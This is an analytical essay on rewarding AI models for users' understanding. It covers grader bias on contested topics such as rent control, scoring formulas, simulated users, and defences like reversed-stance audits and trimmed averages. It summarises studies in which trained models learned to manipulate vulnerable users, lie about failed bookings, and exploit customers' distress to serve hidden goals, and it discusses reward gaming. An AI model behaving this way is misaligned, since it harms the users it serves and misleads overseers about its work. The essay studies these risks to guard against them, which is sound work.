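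Hiring committees can question candidates about their work. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports a proposal for these committees by a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and would test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them. One suggested method is a chalk talk, in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard. A committee member could then remove an assumption from a theorem and ask which step of the proof fails.

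Such questioning takes time, which is one reason to limit the number of papers. According to Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, many European committees already ask for only three. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research and what part they played in it, but he suspects that departments would be uneasy about letting an AI do this.

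## How the assistant's own views can become the answer key

An AI interviewer can check a candidate's answers about a theorem against the proof. If it asked the tenant about rent control, it would have no proof to check her answers against, and the model's own position on housing could decide her marks without anyone intending it.

### Where opinions get in

An opinion is hardest to spot in the choice of questions. A quiz on the proposed rent cap could have five questions about owners selling their flats and none about families who have to move when their rent goes up. Each question might have a correct, well-sourced answer, but users would score best by learning one side's case.

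Many graders compare the user's reply with a reference answer. Suppose the question is "What is the main effect of rent control?" and the reference answer is "It reduces the supply of homes." A tenant who writes "It lets people stay where they live" gets no credit, even though rent control can have both effects and which is the main one depends partly on what matters to her.

A rubric's wording can favour one side. Someone who has read the research and thinks rent caps do little harm will struggle to meet the criterion "recognises the unintended consequences of price controls". Opponents of rent caps would have similar trouble with "considers the human cost of rising rents".

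A simulator that supplies outcomes also needs a standard for judging them. It could score the tenant's town by the number of homes built or by the number of evictions, and this choice could determine which vote looks wise.

Someone also has to decide which claims are settled. Whether the developer lists "caps discourage building" as settled or disputed determines whether a tenant counts as wrong for doubting it or for being sure of it.

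In the worst case, the same model teaches the tenant, writes the reference answer and marks her reply. It tells her that the cap is a mistake because it would shrink the supply of homes, then asks her what is wrong with the cap. She repeats what it told her and gets full marks. If it also told her, wrongly, that the cap exempts new buildings, the reference answer would contain the same error. She would still get full marks, while someone who had read the proposal would lose some. The developer would see excellent scores and could not tell from them that the model had only compared users' answers with its own.

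*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that give balanced answers also mark fairly. It used five models, including GPT-4o, and questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When answering, the models could call a question debatable, and often did. When comparing two short arguments, one for each side, they could declare a tie but were much more likely to pick a winner. In another test, models debated each other in front of a model judge, and the judge's tendency to take sides hardly depended on which models were debating. These are older models, but the results show that balanced answers are poor evidence of balanced marking.

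### Rewarding agreement

A simple scoring rule shows what an imported view does to training. Suppose the tenant states a probability b that the cap would do more harm than good. The grader's own probability is g, and her score is

S = −(b − g)²

This is like the Brier score for forecasts, but with the grader's opinion in place of the outcome. The score is highest when b = g. The formula doesn't include evidence about rent control, so a sound argument, a false one and flattery all earn the same reward if they move her belief by the same amount.

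If the conversation moves her belief from b₀ to b₁, the gain is

gain = (b₁ − b₀)(2g − b₀ − b₁)

Suppose she starts at 0.5 and has one of three conversations. The table shows how two graders would score each conversation, one nearly sure that the cap is harmful and the other nearly sure that it isn't.

| Conversation | Belief afterwards | Gain if g = 0.9 | Gain if g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided case against the cap | 0.7 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
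| Sound study of a cap that worked | 0.4 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Best arguments on both sides | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The third conversation may have taught the tenant the most, but neither grader rewards it. The first grader rewards the one-sided case and penalises the sound study. Changing the grader changes the reward for the one-sided case by 0.32, although the tenant and the assistant said the same things. A developer can test any scoring method by scoring the same conversation under two opposite reference views. If the scores differ, they depend on whose opinion the grader used.

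### The views that models express

This matters in practice only if models have views to bring into their marking. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), an early large comparison, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model's judgements also varied with the language of the prompt, so translating a rubric could change the marks.

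Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed 43 models on the same scales as American politicians, judges and voters. The models looked moderate on the main party divide compared with members of Congress. But on 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters, every model they scored fell on the Democratic side. About half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

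Much of this lean seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after that training. On a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4, the models moved between 1.0 and 3.4 points towards the Democrats. But a model's overall lean poorly predicts its position on a single issue. Mistral Large was liberal on health care and strongly conservative on policing. A developer would therefore have to measure a grader's position on rent control directly.

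A model that leans to one side doesn't necessarily persuade anyone. Aldahoul and colleagues also had 1,523 Americans discuss policies such as gun control and taxes with a model for three minutes. They chose models with known positions on each topic and told some of them to argue for their side. Averaged over all conversations, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. Almost all of this came from the models told to argue, which had an effect 10.6 points larger than the others. Models that just discussed the topic had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the study was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said would matter.

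This is reassuring about ordinary conversations, at least short ones, but not about training that rewards agreement. Rewarding an assistant for moving users towards the grader's belief would in effect give it the instruction that produced the effect in this experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. An assistant that learned to bring users round to a grader's opinion might therefore leave them less accurately informed.

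Models can shift voting preferences too. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, people talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a model favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the effect in a real campaign is uncertain because participants knew the model would try to persuade them. In newer experiments, models had sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*) and outperformed skilled human persuaders (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

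A developer who removed every voting recommendation would address only a tiny share of the conversations in which the assistant's own views could matter. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

### Taking over the assistant's beliefs

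A tenant who comes to agree with the assistant may have weighed its arguments or just adopted its conclusion. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call the second case belief offloading and give three conditions for it. The person adopts a belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote (uptake), reasons from it or acts on it (formation), and still holds it in later situations (integration). The tenant might accept that the cap is a mistake because the assistant said so, vote against it, and a year later oppose a different housing law because of that belief.

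Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which someone asks an AI to collect the arguments for and against a policy but makes up their own mind. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common either is. Still, the distinction shows a weakness in the agreement score, which would reward both equally.

A grader could test for the difference by asking the tenant what she would think if the assistant had reached the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If she would change her vote without asking for a reason, she has probably offloaded the belief to the assistant. This isn't always a failing, since people rightly rely on doctors and encyclopedias for things they can't check. But an offloaded belief would be a poor basis for rewarding the assistant for her understanding of rent control.

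### Predicting the assistant's answers

Another score measures how well users predict the assistant's answer to a new question. The developer checks the predictions by asking the assistant the question, so the answer key is exact and very easy to produce. The score also appears to avoid opinions altogether.

Researchers use this method to test whether explanations make a model's behaviour predictable. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a variation of the question. In one pair, the questions were whether a cheetah could outrun a car and whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants were told to predict the model's answer, not give their own. They predicted better when they could also read the model's explanation. Model judges also predicted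 better with the explanation, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one.

The method suits that purpose, but it measures familiarity with the assistant. Suppose the assistant answers ten factual yes-or-no questions about the rent proposal and gets three wrong. One tenant has talked to it for weeks, believes everything it writes, and predicts all ten answers. Another has read the proposal and knows all ten correct answers, but assumes the assistant does too and so predicts only seven.

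| | Predicts the assistant | Knows the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Regular user of the assistant | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Reader of the proposal | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A reward for prediction would favour the first tenant. It would also encourage the assistant to become predictable, for example by opposing every kind of price control regardless of the details. Hong and Roth describe a related problem called anchoring, in which a judge repeats the model's original answer when predicting its next one, even if the original was wrong.

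Asking users to predict the assistant's answer can be useful alongside a question about the facts. If the tenant expects the assistant to get the notice period wrong and knows the right one, she understands both the proposal and when to distrust the assistant. But without an answer key for the facts, a grader can't tell her apart from someone who has only learned how the assistant tends to answer.

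### Fairer questions and marks

If a quiz asks who makes each claim, as the earlier one on rent control did, a grader can mark the answers without deciding who is right. But the writer of the question can still choose whom to name. "Most economists say that caps reduce supply" and "Landlords say that caps reduce supply" may both be true but leave very different impressions. The developer could limit this choice with a fixed rule, such as using both campaigns' material and surveys of researchers for every topic. Even then, users could learn who makes each claim without being able to judge the claims themselves.

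Grading the user's reasoning, not the conclusion, tests more of the user's understanding. Radharapu and colleagues provide some support for this. When their models scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, they often gave both sides equal scores if both were well argued. The models still took sides more often than when they answered the questions themselves, especially on controversial questions, but they did so even more when comparing the arguments directly. A developer should therefore have the grader score each explanation separately instead of asking which of two is better.

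Subtracting a baseline removes some of the remaining bias. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) measures changes in models' political stance and assumes that the judges' bias stays roughly constant, so that it cancels out. When the grader scores users' explanations, its bias cancels out only if the user doesn't change sides. Suppose a grader gives one extra mark to any explanation that opposes the cap. If the tenant opposes it both before and after the conversation, the extra mark cancels out of her gain. If she switches from supporting it to opposing it, her gain is one mark too high, and the assistant is rewarded for changing her mind.

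A reversed-stance audit can find this extra mark. The developer takes an explanation against the cap, writes an equally good one in favour, and has the grader score each separately. The average difference over many pairs shows which side the grader favours. If the difference typically varies by two marks between pairs, the developer could use 100 pairs to measure the average to within about 0.4 marks.

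The weak point is the requirement that the explanations be "equally good". If economists write the explanations against the cap and a model writes the replies, a gap may reflect the quality of the writing. Supporters and opponents could instead write their own explanations, and people from both sides could match these for quality before the grader sees them. An audit also can't detect an opinion in the choice of questions, because both explanations answer the same questions.

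### Choosing the graders

Using a separate model as the grader prevents an assistant from grading its own work. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models for favouritism between countries in conflict, used a judge from a company whose models it wasn't testing. A second judge from another company produced consistent rankings, and hiding the countries' names had little effect on the scores. In the rent control example, a separate grader that had read the proposal would catch the invented exemption for new buildings. It would help less with opinions the models share, since Aldahoul and colleagues found models from many companies on the same side of the voter scale.

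A mixed panel is meant to deal with shared opinions, but it works only if its members really differ. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judges that it had found to be relatively left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. On its scale, where positive scores mean left-leaning, the judges' scores averaged 50.1 for a clearly left-wing reply, −62.3 for a clearly right-wing one, and 15.5 for a reply meant to be balanced. Their scores for the balanced reply were close together, so all three placed it somewhat left of centre. This agreement doesn't show whether the judges shared a bias or the reply really did lean left.

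Model judges don't always agree closely. Aldahoul and colleagues had three judges label answers to real political questions as liberal, conservative or neutral. The judges' agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 in *PoliticsBench*. The tasks differed, but answers to real questions may be harder to classify than replies to a benchmark's prompts.

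Even a panel with real differences can import a view if the developer averages its opinions. With one grader at 0.9 and another at 0.1, the average agreement score is

average = −(b − 0.5)² − 0.16

This is highest at b = 0.5, so the assistant would be rewarded most for making everyone undecided, including people with good reasons to be sure. Panels work better for marking reasoning. A supporter and an opponent of the cap could each mark the tenant's explanation, with only the lower mark counting, so the assistant couldn't gain by preparing her to please just one of them.

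The developer can also withhold the reward when informed graders disagree. In the earlier table, the two graders disagree about whether the one-sided case and the sound study helped, so neither conversation would earn a reward. The graders might still agree that the tenant misread the yearly limit on increases or failed to answer an objection. If the developer withheld the reward only for the items the graders disagree on, the marks they agree on would still count.

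This is probably the safest of the defences but also the one with the biggest drawback, because on the most contested points the assistant would learn nothing from the user's score. The rule also depends on who counts as informed. If every grader came from the same profession, or every model had similar training, they could all give the same opinion and the developer would mistake it for a fact.

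### Is neutral marking false balance?

Neutral marking could reward ignorance. Suppose the tenant writes that some people think rent caps reduce building and others don't, so nobody knows. A grader trying not to take sides might give her full marks, even though one claim may have far more evidence behind it. A user who asked about vaccines and came away thinking the evidence was evenly split would be worse informed than before.

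The reply is to mark claims of fact by the evidence and leave only the overall verdict unmarked. The tenant should lose a mark if she doesn't know that most economists expect the cap to do harm, but not for voting for it because she puts current tenants first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes a similar approach. It asks the assistant to make the best case for every significant view, but to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". It also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view.

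Developers still have to decide which claims are settled. Radharapu and colleagues concede that people may disagree about whether a question is open at all, such as whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. They add that developers may sometimes want a model to take a stand even where people disagree. A developer can make the list of settled claims less arbitrary by publishing it with the evidence for each claim and letting people outside the company challenge it. Some errors will remain. A developer who guards only against listing open claims as settled, which builds a view into the answer key, will more often list settled claims as open, which creates false balance.

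A deeper objection is that no marking is free of values. Buyl and colleagues cite the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who argued that ideological neutrality is an ill-posed idea, and Chantal Mouffe, who prefers openly competing views to a supposedly neutral one. A rubric that gives marks for handling objections and uncertainty favours a certain kind of thinker. A tenant who votes for the cap because a union she has trusted for thirty years recommends it may score badly, even if her trust is well founded.

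This objection is correct, but it doesn't make all marking equally partisan. Requiring everyone to answer an objection still lets them vote either way, while a reference answer that calls the cap a mistake favors one vote. Before using a rubric, the developer can check whether both supporters and opponents of the cap accept it. The developer can also give marks for explaining well why a source deserves trust. Mouffe's position suggests offering several graders with openly different views, though users might then choose the one that agrees with them.

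The companies' own documents show that they don't aim for complete neutrality either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the assistant not to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and generally to discuss moral questions without taking a stance. But it tells it to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". It also hopes that AI will help people "be smarter and saner" and see more truly "by their own lights", and acknowledges that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral".

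These passages describe how an assistant should talk to people, but a developer would also have to apply them to the model that marks users' answers. That model's marks could be biased on subjects other than politics. A critique on the University of Oxford page *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic might affect its replies to people comparing it with competitors. If Anthropic's own model also marked what those people had understood, the same loyalty could affect their scores. A rival's model could be biased the other way, so someone independent of both companies would need to write the answer key.

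## Training on these signals: simulated users, delay and gaming

Training an assistant on even a fair score can encourage behaviour that raises the score without helping the user. Real users learn slowly, and each can learn the same thing only once, so developers tend to replace them with simulated users, which introduces further errors.

### From a conversation to an update

Suppose a developer wants to reward an assistant for the tenant's understanding of the rent cap. The assistant holds four conversations that start from her question and differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. After each conversation, the tenant loses access to the assistant and later answers a probe. A grader scores her answer.

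If the four scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, their average is 0.5. GRPO, a common training algorithm, makes the replies in the 0.9 conversation more likely and those in the 0.2 and 0.4 conversations less likely. The developer then repeats the process with other questions and the updated model.

Each conversation gets only one score, though it may contain many replies. If the assistant's second reply confused the tenant and its third cleared things up, the simplest version of the algorithm credits both equally. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) review ways to assign credit more precisely in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* A developer can score each reply immediately, for example by predicting whether the student will get the next question right. This gives the algorithm more to learn from, but the assistant can more easily raise such scores without teaching anything.

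The developer can also simulate many continuations from each point in the conversation to estimate the final score, then reward each reply by how much it changes that estimate. If the tenant's expected final score is 0.50 after the first reply, 0.45 after the second and 0.70 after the third, the second reply gets −0.05 and the third gets +0.25. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how realistic the simulation is.

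This process is hard to run with real users. The tenant can't forget a reply and hear a different one, so the developer would need four similar tenants for the four conversations, and differences between the tenants would add noise. Early versions of the assistant might also give them bad advice.

The delay is a bigger problem. If the developer has to wait a week before each update for users to answer a probe, a thousand updates take 19 years. The developer could save time by training on conversations with older versions of the assistant, but those conversations become less informative as the assistant changes. Simulated users answer within seconds, and the developer can reset them after every conversation.

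### Simulated users who are too cooperative

The choice of simulated user can determine whether training helps real people at all. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. Two judge models scored each whole conversation from 0 to 10. Afterwards, 283 people talked to the assistants and chose between them.

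When the simulated user was a language model told to play a person, the trained assistant earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the original only 51% of the time, about chance. When the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. The study measured preference, so it doesn't show whether either assistant taught people more.

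Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, suggest why having a model play a person isn't enough. They had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the real ones, gave all their details at the start, rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, and rated it more favourably. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of real people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

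How closely a simulator resembles real users may not be the right test either. UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on this index, below many models that simply played a role, although it was fine-tuned on real messages in much the same way as the successful simulator in the study by Suh and colleagues. The tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that the most lifelike simulator will train the best assistant. For a reward based on understanding, the simulator also has to learn from a reply what real people would. The simulated reader in *KnowledgeGain* matched real readers' gains only weakly.

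### StudentSim and the chess tutor

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on records of real learners. They wanted each simulator to have both fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well it reproduces a particular student's answers, including the mistakes. Responsiveness is how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a tutor's guidance.

One student's records are too few to train a model from scratch, so training has two stages. For chess, the researchers first trained a small language model on 100,000 records of 100 players, which taught it common mistakes and how players revise a move after guidance. They then made a separate copy for each of 30 other players and trained it on 1,000 of that player's records. They did the same with fewer records for 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. For comparison, they gave GPT-5.4 each student's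 history and asked it to imitate the student.

| Subject | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The chess result is strong, since predicting a player's exact move is hard. The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks. The simulator had to pick the student's answer from four options, and students answered correctly 70.6% of the time. A program that always chose the correct answer would therefore have scored 0.71 for fidelity, higher than StudentSim, without predicting any of the students' mistakes.

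Yang and colleagues then used the simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor received a position and a player's bad move and wrote guidance. The simulated player read it and chose again, and the chess program Stockfish measured how much better the new move was. An improvement worth one pawn earned a reward of about 0.2, and one worth five pawns earned about 0.76, with a maximum of 1. Two checks could reduce the reward, one for false statements about the board and one for guidance that didn't teach by asking questions, the style the researchers had chosen.

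Eight competitive players rated the guidance without knowing which tutor had written it.

| Tutor | No misleading error | Teaching (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim and both checks | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on every measure, but the training with GPT-5.4 had neither check. The biggest gains were in accuracy and in fit to a student who likes being asked questions, and each check directly rewarded one of these. The better simulated student may therefore explain only part of the improvement. Also, the raters judged explanations, and nobody tested whether players who read them played better afterwards. Few papers on tutoring measure learning directly. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues examined,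 ten did so in humans, and only one met their standard for evidence of transfer to new material or delayed retention.

Without the check on style, the tutor could also have received a higher reward by telling the simulated player the right move. The player found that move 99.6% of the time after guidance that explained the correction directly, compared with 76.5% after questions that only hinted at it. Testing the player on a new position would be a better measure of understanding, as with the changed cases for rent control.

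### Responsive or easily persuaded?

StudentSim works because the right answers are known in advance. Stockfish supplies the best chess move, teachers supply the corrected English, and an audited answer key covers the mathematics. The guidance in the training records always points towards the right answer, so a simulator that follows the guidance also learns something true.

The tenant's vote has no such answer. If the developer scored a simulated tenant on whether she moved in the direction of the guidance, a highly responsive tenant would oppose rent control after an argument against it and support it again after an argument for it. An assistant trained on her responses would learn to persuade. Researchers who study manipulation already measure this kind of movement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) suggests tracking changes in people's beliefs as a short-term sign that an AI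 with a hidden goal has influenced them.

A simulated tenant should also be able to reject a bad argument, but training on StudentSim's records gives a simulator no practice at this. A developer could test for it with sound and flawed arguments on both sides of the dispute, scored the same way as the ecology student's search for planted mistakes. A simulator that accepts every argument would score 0, however responsive it is. Accepting an argument here means agreeing that its reasons support its conclusion, so the tenant can accept one and still vote the other way. Real people also accept some flawed arguments, so the developer should aim to match their score, not for a perfect one.

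### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on simulated users' approval can go badly wrong. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs. Most rated the chatbot highly for sensible advice, but some rated it highly for encouraging the urge.

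Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage the harmful behaviour. It continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish it from the original model, because those tests didn't contain the cues.

Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's test scores. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked somewhat better, but a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings instead learned the subtler manipulation of talking people out of booking.

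The models were small by current standards, and Williams and colleagues simulated the users because of the cost and ethical problems of training with real people. Later work supports the concern in different settings. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly told it to promote the other. For example, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

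Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money problems to promote the goal. Among the nine open models, the share of exploitative replies was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money wasn't an issue. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were exploited slightly less often than those who said they did. The study shows that many recent models can use a user's weakness to persuade them when this serves a goal. Because the models were following instructions, it doesn't show that training on understanding would produce the same behaviour.

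User ratings are unlikely to reveal the problem. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o advisers with a hidden goal multiplied the odds of people choosing the worse option by five to eight. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

Rewards for understanding could create a similar incentive. Suppose 2% of users repeat an assistant's phrases so fluently that the grader mistakes the repetition for reasoning. The assistant would get the highest reward by giving those users slogans to repeat and teaching everyone else properly, and its average score would still look excellent.

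### When manipulation pays

*Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback* (Gupta, 2026) extends hindsight simulation from one simulated user to a varied population. Each simulated user acts on a reply, a grader scores the outcome from 0 to 1, and the average score is the reward. Gupta calculates how many of these users must be vulnerable for manipulation to increase the reward. The note contains proofs but no experiments.

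Suppose an honest reply has an average true value of H. A manipulative reply has a lower value, M, for ordinary users, but a share ε of users can be manipulated into a grade of G, however badly it serves them. The rewards are

honest reply: H

manipulative reply: (1 − ε) · M + ε · G

The manipulative reply earns more when (1 − ε) · M + ε · G > H. Moving M to the other side gives ε · (G − M) > H − M, so manipulation pays when

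ε > (H − M) / (G − M)

If H is 0.70, M is 0.69 and G is 1, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3.2%. With 2% vulnerable users, the manipulative reply averages 0.696, which is below H, but with 5% it averages 0.706, which is above H. If the manipulative reply scored only 0.50 with ordinary users, the threshold would rise to 40%. Training is therefore most likely to favor manipulation that barely lowers the score with ordinary users, such as adding a little flattery to sound advice.

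This calculation assumes that everyone gets the same reply. If the assistant can recognise vulnerable users and only the recipient's grade counts, the threshold falls to zero, because manipulating them doesn't lower its grades from other users. Gupta uses the formula to explain the 2% result, but the zero threshold fits that result better, because the chatbot in that experiment could tell users apart and each user rated their own conversation.

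Gupta's defence is to have a new random panel of simulated users grade every reply, whoever it was written for. This works less well for personal advice, because a reply that suits a nurse who loves emergency work might suit few other nurses. The developer could draw the panel only from simulated users who would have sent the same message, but this may bring the problem back. If the message is "You're the only one I can talk to", much of the panel may be vulnerable.

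The note also replaces the ordinary average with a trimmed one, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest grades. Suppose 100 simulated users grade the replies in the earlier example, and four of them are vulnerable. The manipulative reply gets four grades of 1 and 96 of 0.69, so its average is 0.702, slightly higher than the honest reply's 0.70. After the developer discards the five highest and five lowest grades, the manipulative reply's average falls to 0.69, below the honest reply's.

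Trimming happens to work here because the ordinary users all give the same grade. Gupta's proof guarantees the right ranking only when the true difference between the replies is greater than

4α + 2ε / (1 − 2α) + 2s

where α is the share discarded at each end and s allows for chance in choosing the panel. The proof also requires ε to be smaller than α. With α at 5% and ε at 4%, the difference must exceed 0.29 even before allowing for chance. The difference in the example is 0.01.

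Trimming can also hide harm. Suppose a reply is worth 0.72 to 96 of 100 users and 0 to the other four, perhaps because it tells people to stop taking a medicine that those four need. Its ordinary average is 0.69, so an honest reply worth 0.70 to everyone would rank higher. The trimmed average discards the four zeros and gives 0.72, so the harmful reply ranks higher instead. A developer who trims the grades should look at the lowest ones separately.

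The proof depends on calibration, the assumption that simulated grades equal the true value of a reply, on average, for users who can't be manipulated. Gupta calls this the central hypothesis and shows that an error of up to η adds 2η to the difference needed. Trimming can't correct a simulator that overrates private clinics for nearly every nurse, as in the earlier example. A developer could apply the same mathematics to understanding instead of welfare, but would have to show separately, without an answer key, that simulated users learn from each reply what real users would.

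### Leaving the decisions to the user

An assistant can also be trained without anyone judging a user's beliefs or choices. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained programming assistants this way, using an objective called empowerment, which measures how much a person's next action affects what happens later. By this measure, typing a routine line of code has little effect because it is predictable, while choosing how the program should work has more.

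Their method starts with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model estimates how likely each of the next words is, given what comes before it. The assistant then learns to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the next three words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The first two together have a probability of 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86, but adding the third lowers it to 0.34. The assistant therefore learns to suggest only the first two words and leave the less predictable third word to the programmer.

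With simulated programmers, this training raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% compared with more conventional fine-tuning. Eighteen people also wrote code with the empowerment assistant and with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. The study was small and used only competition-style problems, but it suggests that people like an assistant that ends its suggestions at the right point.

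The same idea could help the nurse if the assistant worked out her pay after tax and listed the differences between the contracts, then stopped before recommending a job. But empowerment training doesn't reward the assistant for making sure she understands those differences, so she might be free to choose either job and still be wrong about her pension. The study of programmers didn't test what they had learned either.

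Predictable text can also be very important. A standard clause in the clinic's contract might stop her from working for another local employer for a year, and an assistant that treated the clause as routine would have no reason to point it out. The most predictable way to finish a sentence about rent control might be one side's usual argument. The objective doesn't grade the tenant's opinion, but the assistant could still fill in an opinion for her.

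### Combining the signals

No single probe is safe to train on, but a combination is harder to exploit. After each simulated conversation, the developer can copy the simulated user several times and give each copy a different probe, so that answering one probe doesn't affect the answers to the others. The probes for the tenant might be a quiz on the proposal, a question about a changed version of the case, and a request to state the other side's view.

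The developer then has to combine the gains. Suppose two assistants have these results:

| Assistant | Quiz | Changed case | Other side's view | Average gain | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drills likely quiz answers | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Explains how the policy works | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

An average would favour the drilling. A reward that can't be earned on one probe alone is

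reward = lowest gain − 0.05 × number of false claims

Each gain should be an average over many simulated users, or the lowest gain will mostly reflect bad luck. The explaining assistant earns 0.08 if it makes no false claims and 0.03 if it makes one. The checker should count only claims that a document or strong evidence contradicts, such as a wrong limit on rent increases, because penalising disputed claims would build the checker's own view into the reward. An assistant could avoid the penalty by being vague, but vague replies would do badly on the probes.

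Subtracting the penalty for false claims is safer than multiplying the gain by a number below 1, the method used in the chess tutor's training checks. Multiplying a gain of −0.20 by 0.5 gives −0.10, so a harmful conversation would look less harmful if it contained false claims.

The assistant should never see the probes, and the developer should keep changing them and keep at least one kind out of training. If scores rise on the training probes but not on the reserved one, the assistant is probably learning to score well on the probes without helping users understand more. The developer can also test the assistant with a simulated user that wasn't used in training. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with a simulator based on real messages. This cheap test pointed to the same problem as their study with people.

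Real people still have to provide the final check. The developer can't test them after every update, but can run a randomised trial before releasing a new version, with a probe several days after the conversation. Detecting a small average effect takes about 1,570 users per version, as calculated earlier. About 31 of them would belong to a vulnerable 2%, too few to detect any but a very large effect on that group.

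A better way to look for targeting is to use paired messages, as Jiang and colleagues did. The developer sends the assistant the nurse's question twice, once with "I feel calm about this" and once with "I feel very anxious about this". The reply to the anxious version may reasonably differ, for example by suggesting that she wait before deciding, but it shouldn't use her anxiety as a reason to sign immediately. The developer will have to read many of these replies, because automatic detection is unreliable. Detectors trained for the task identified exploitative sales pitches with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose models averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training.

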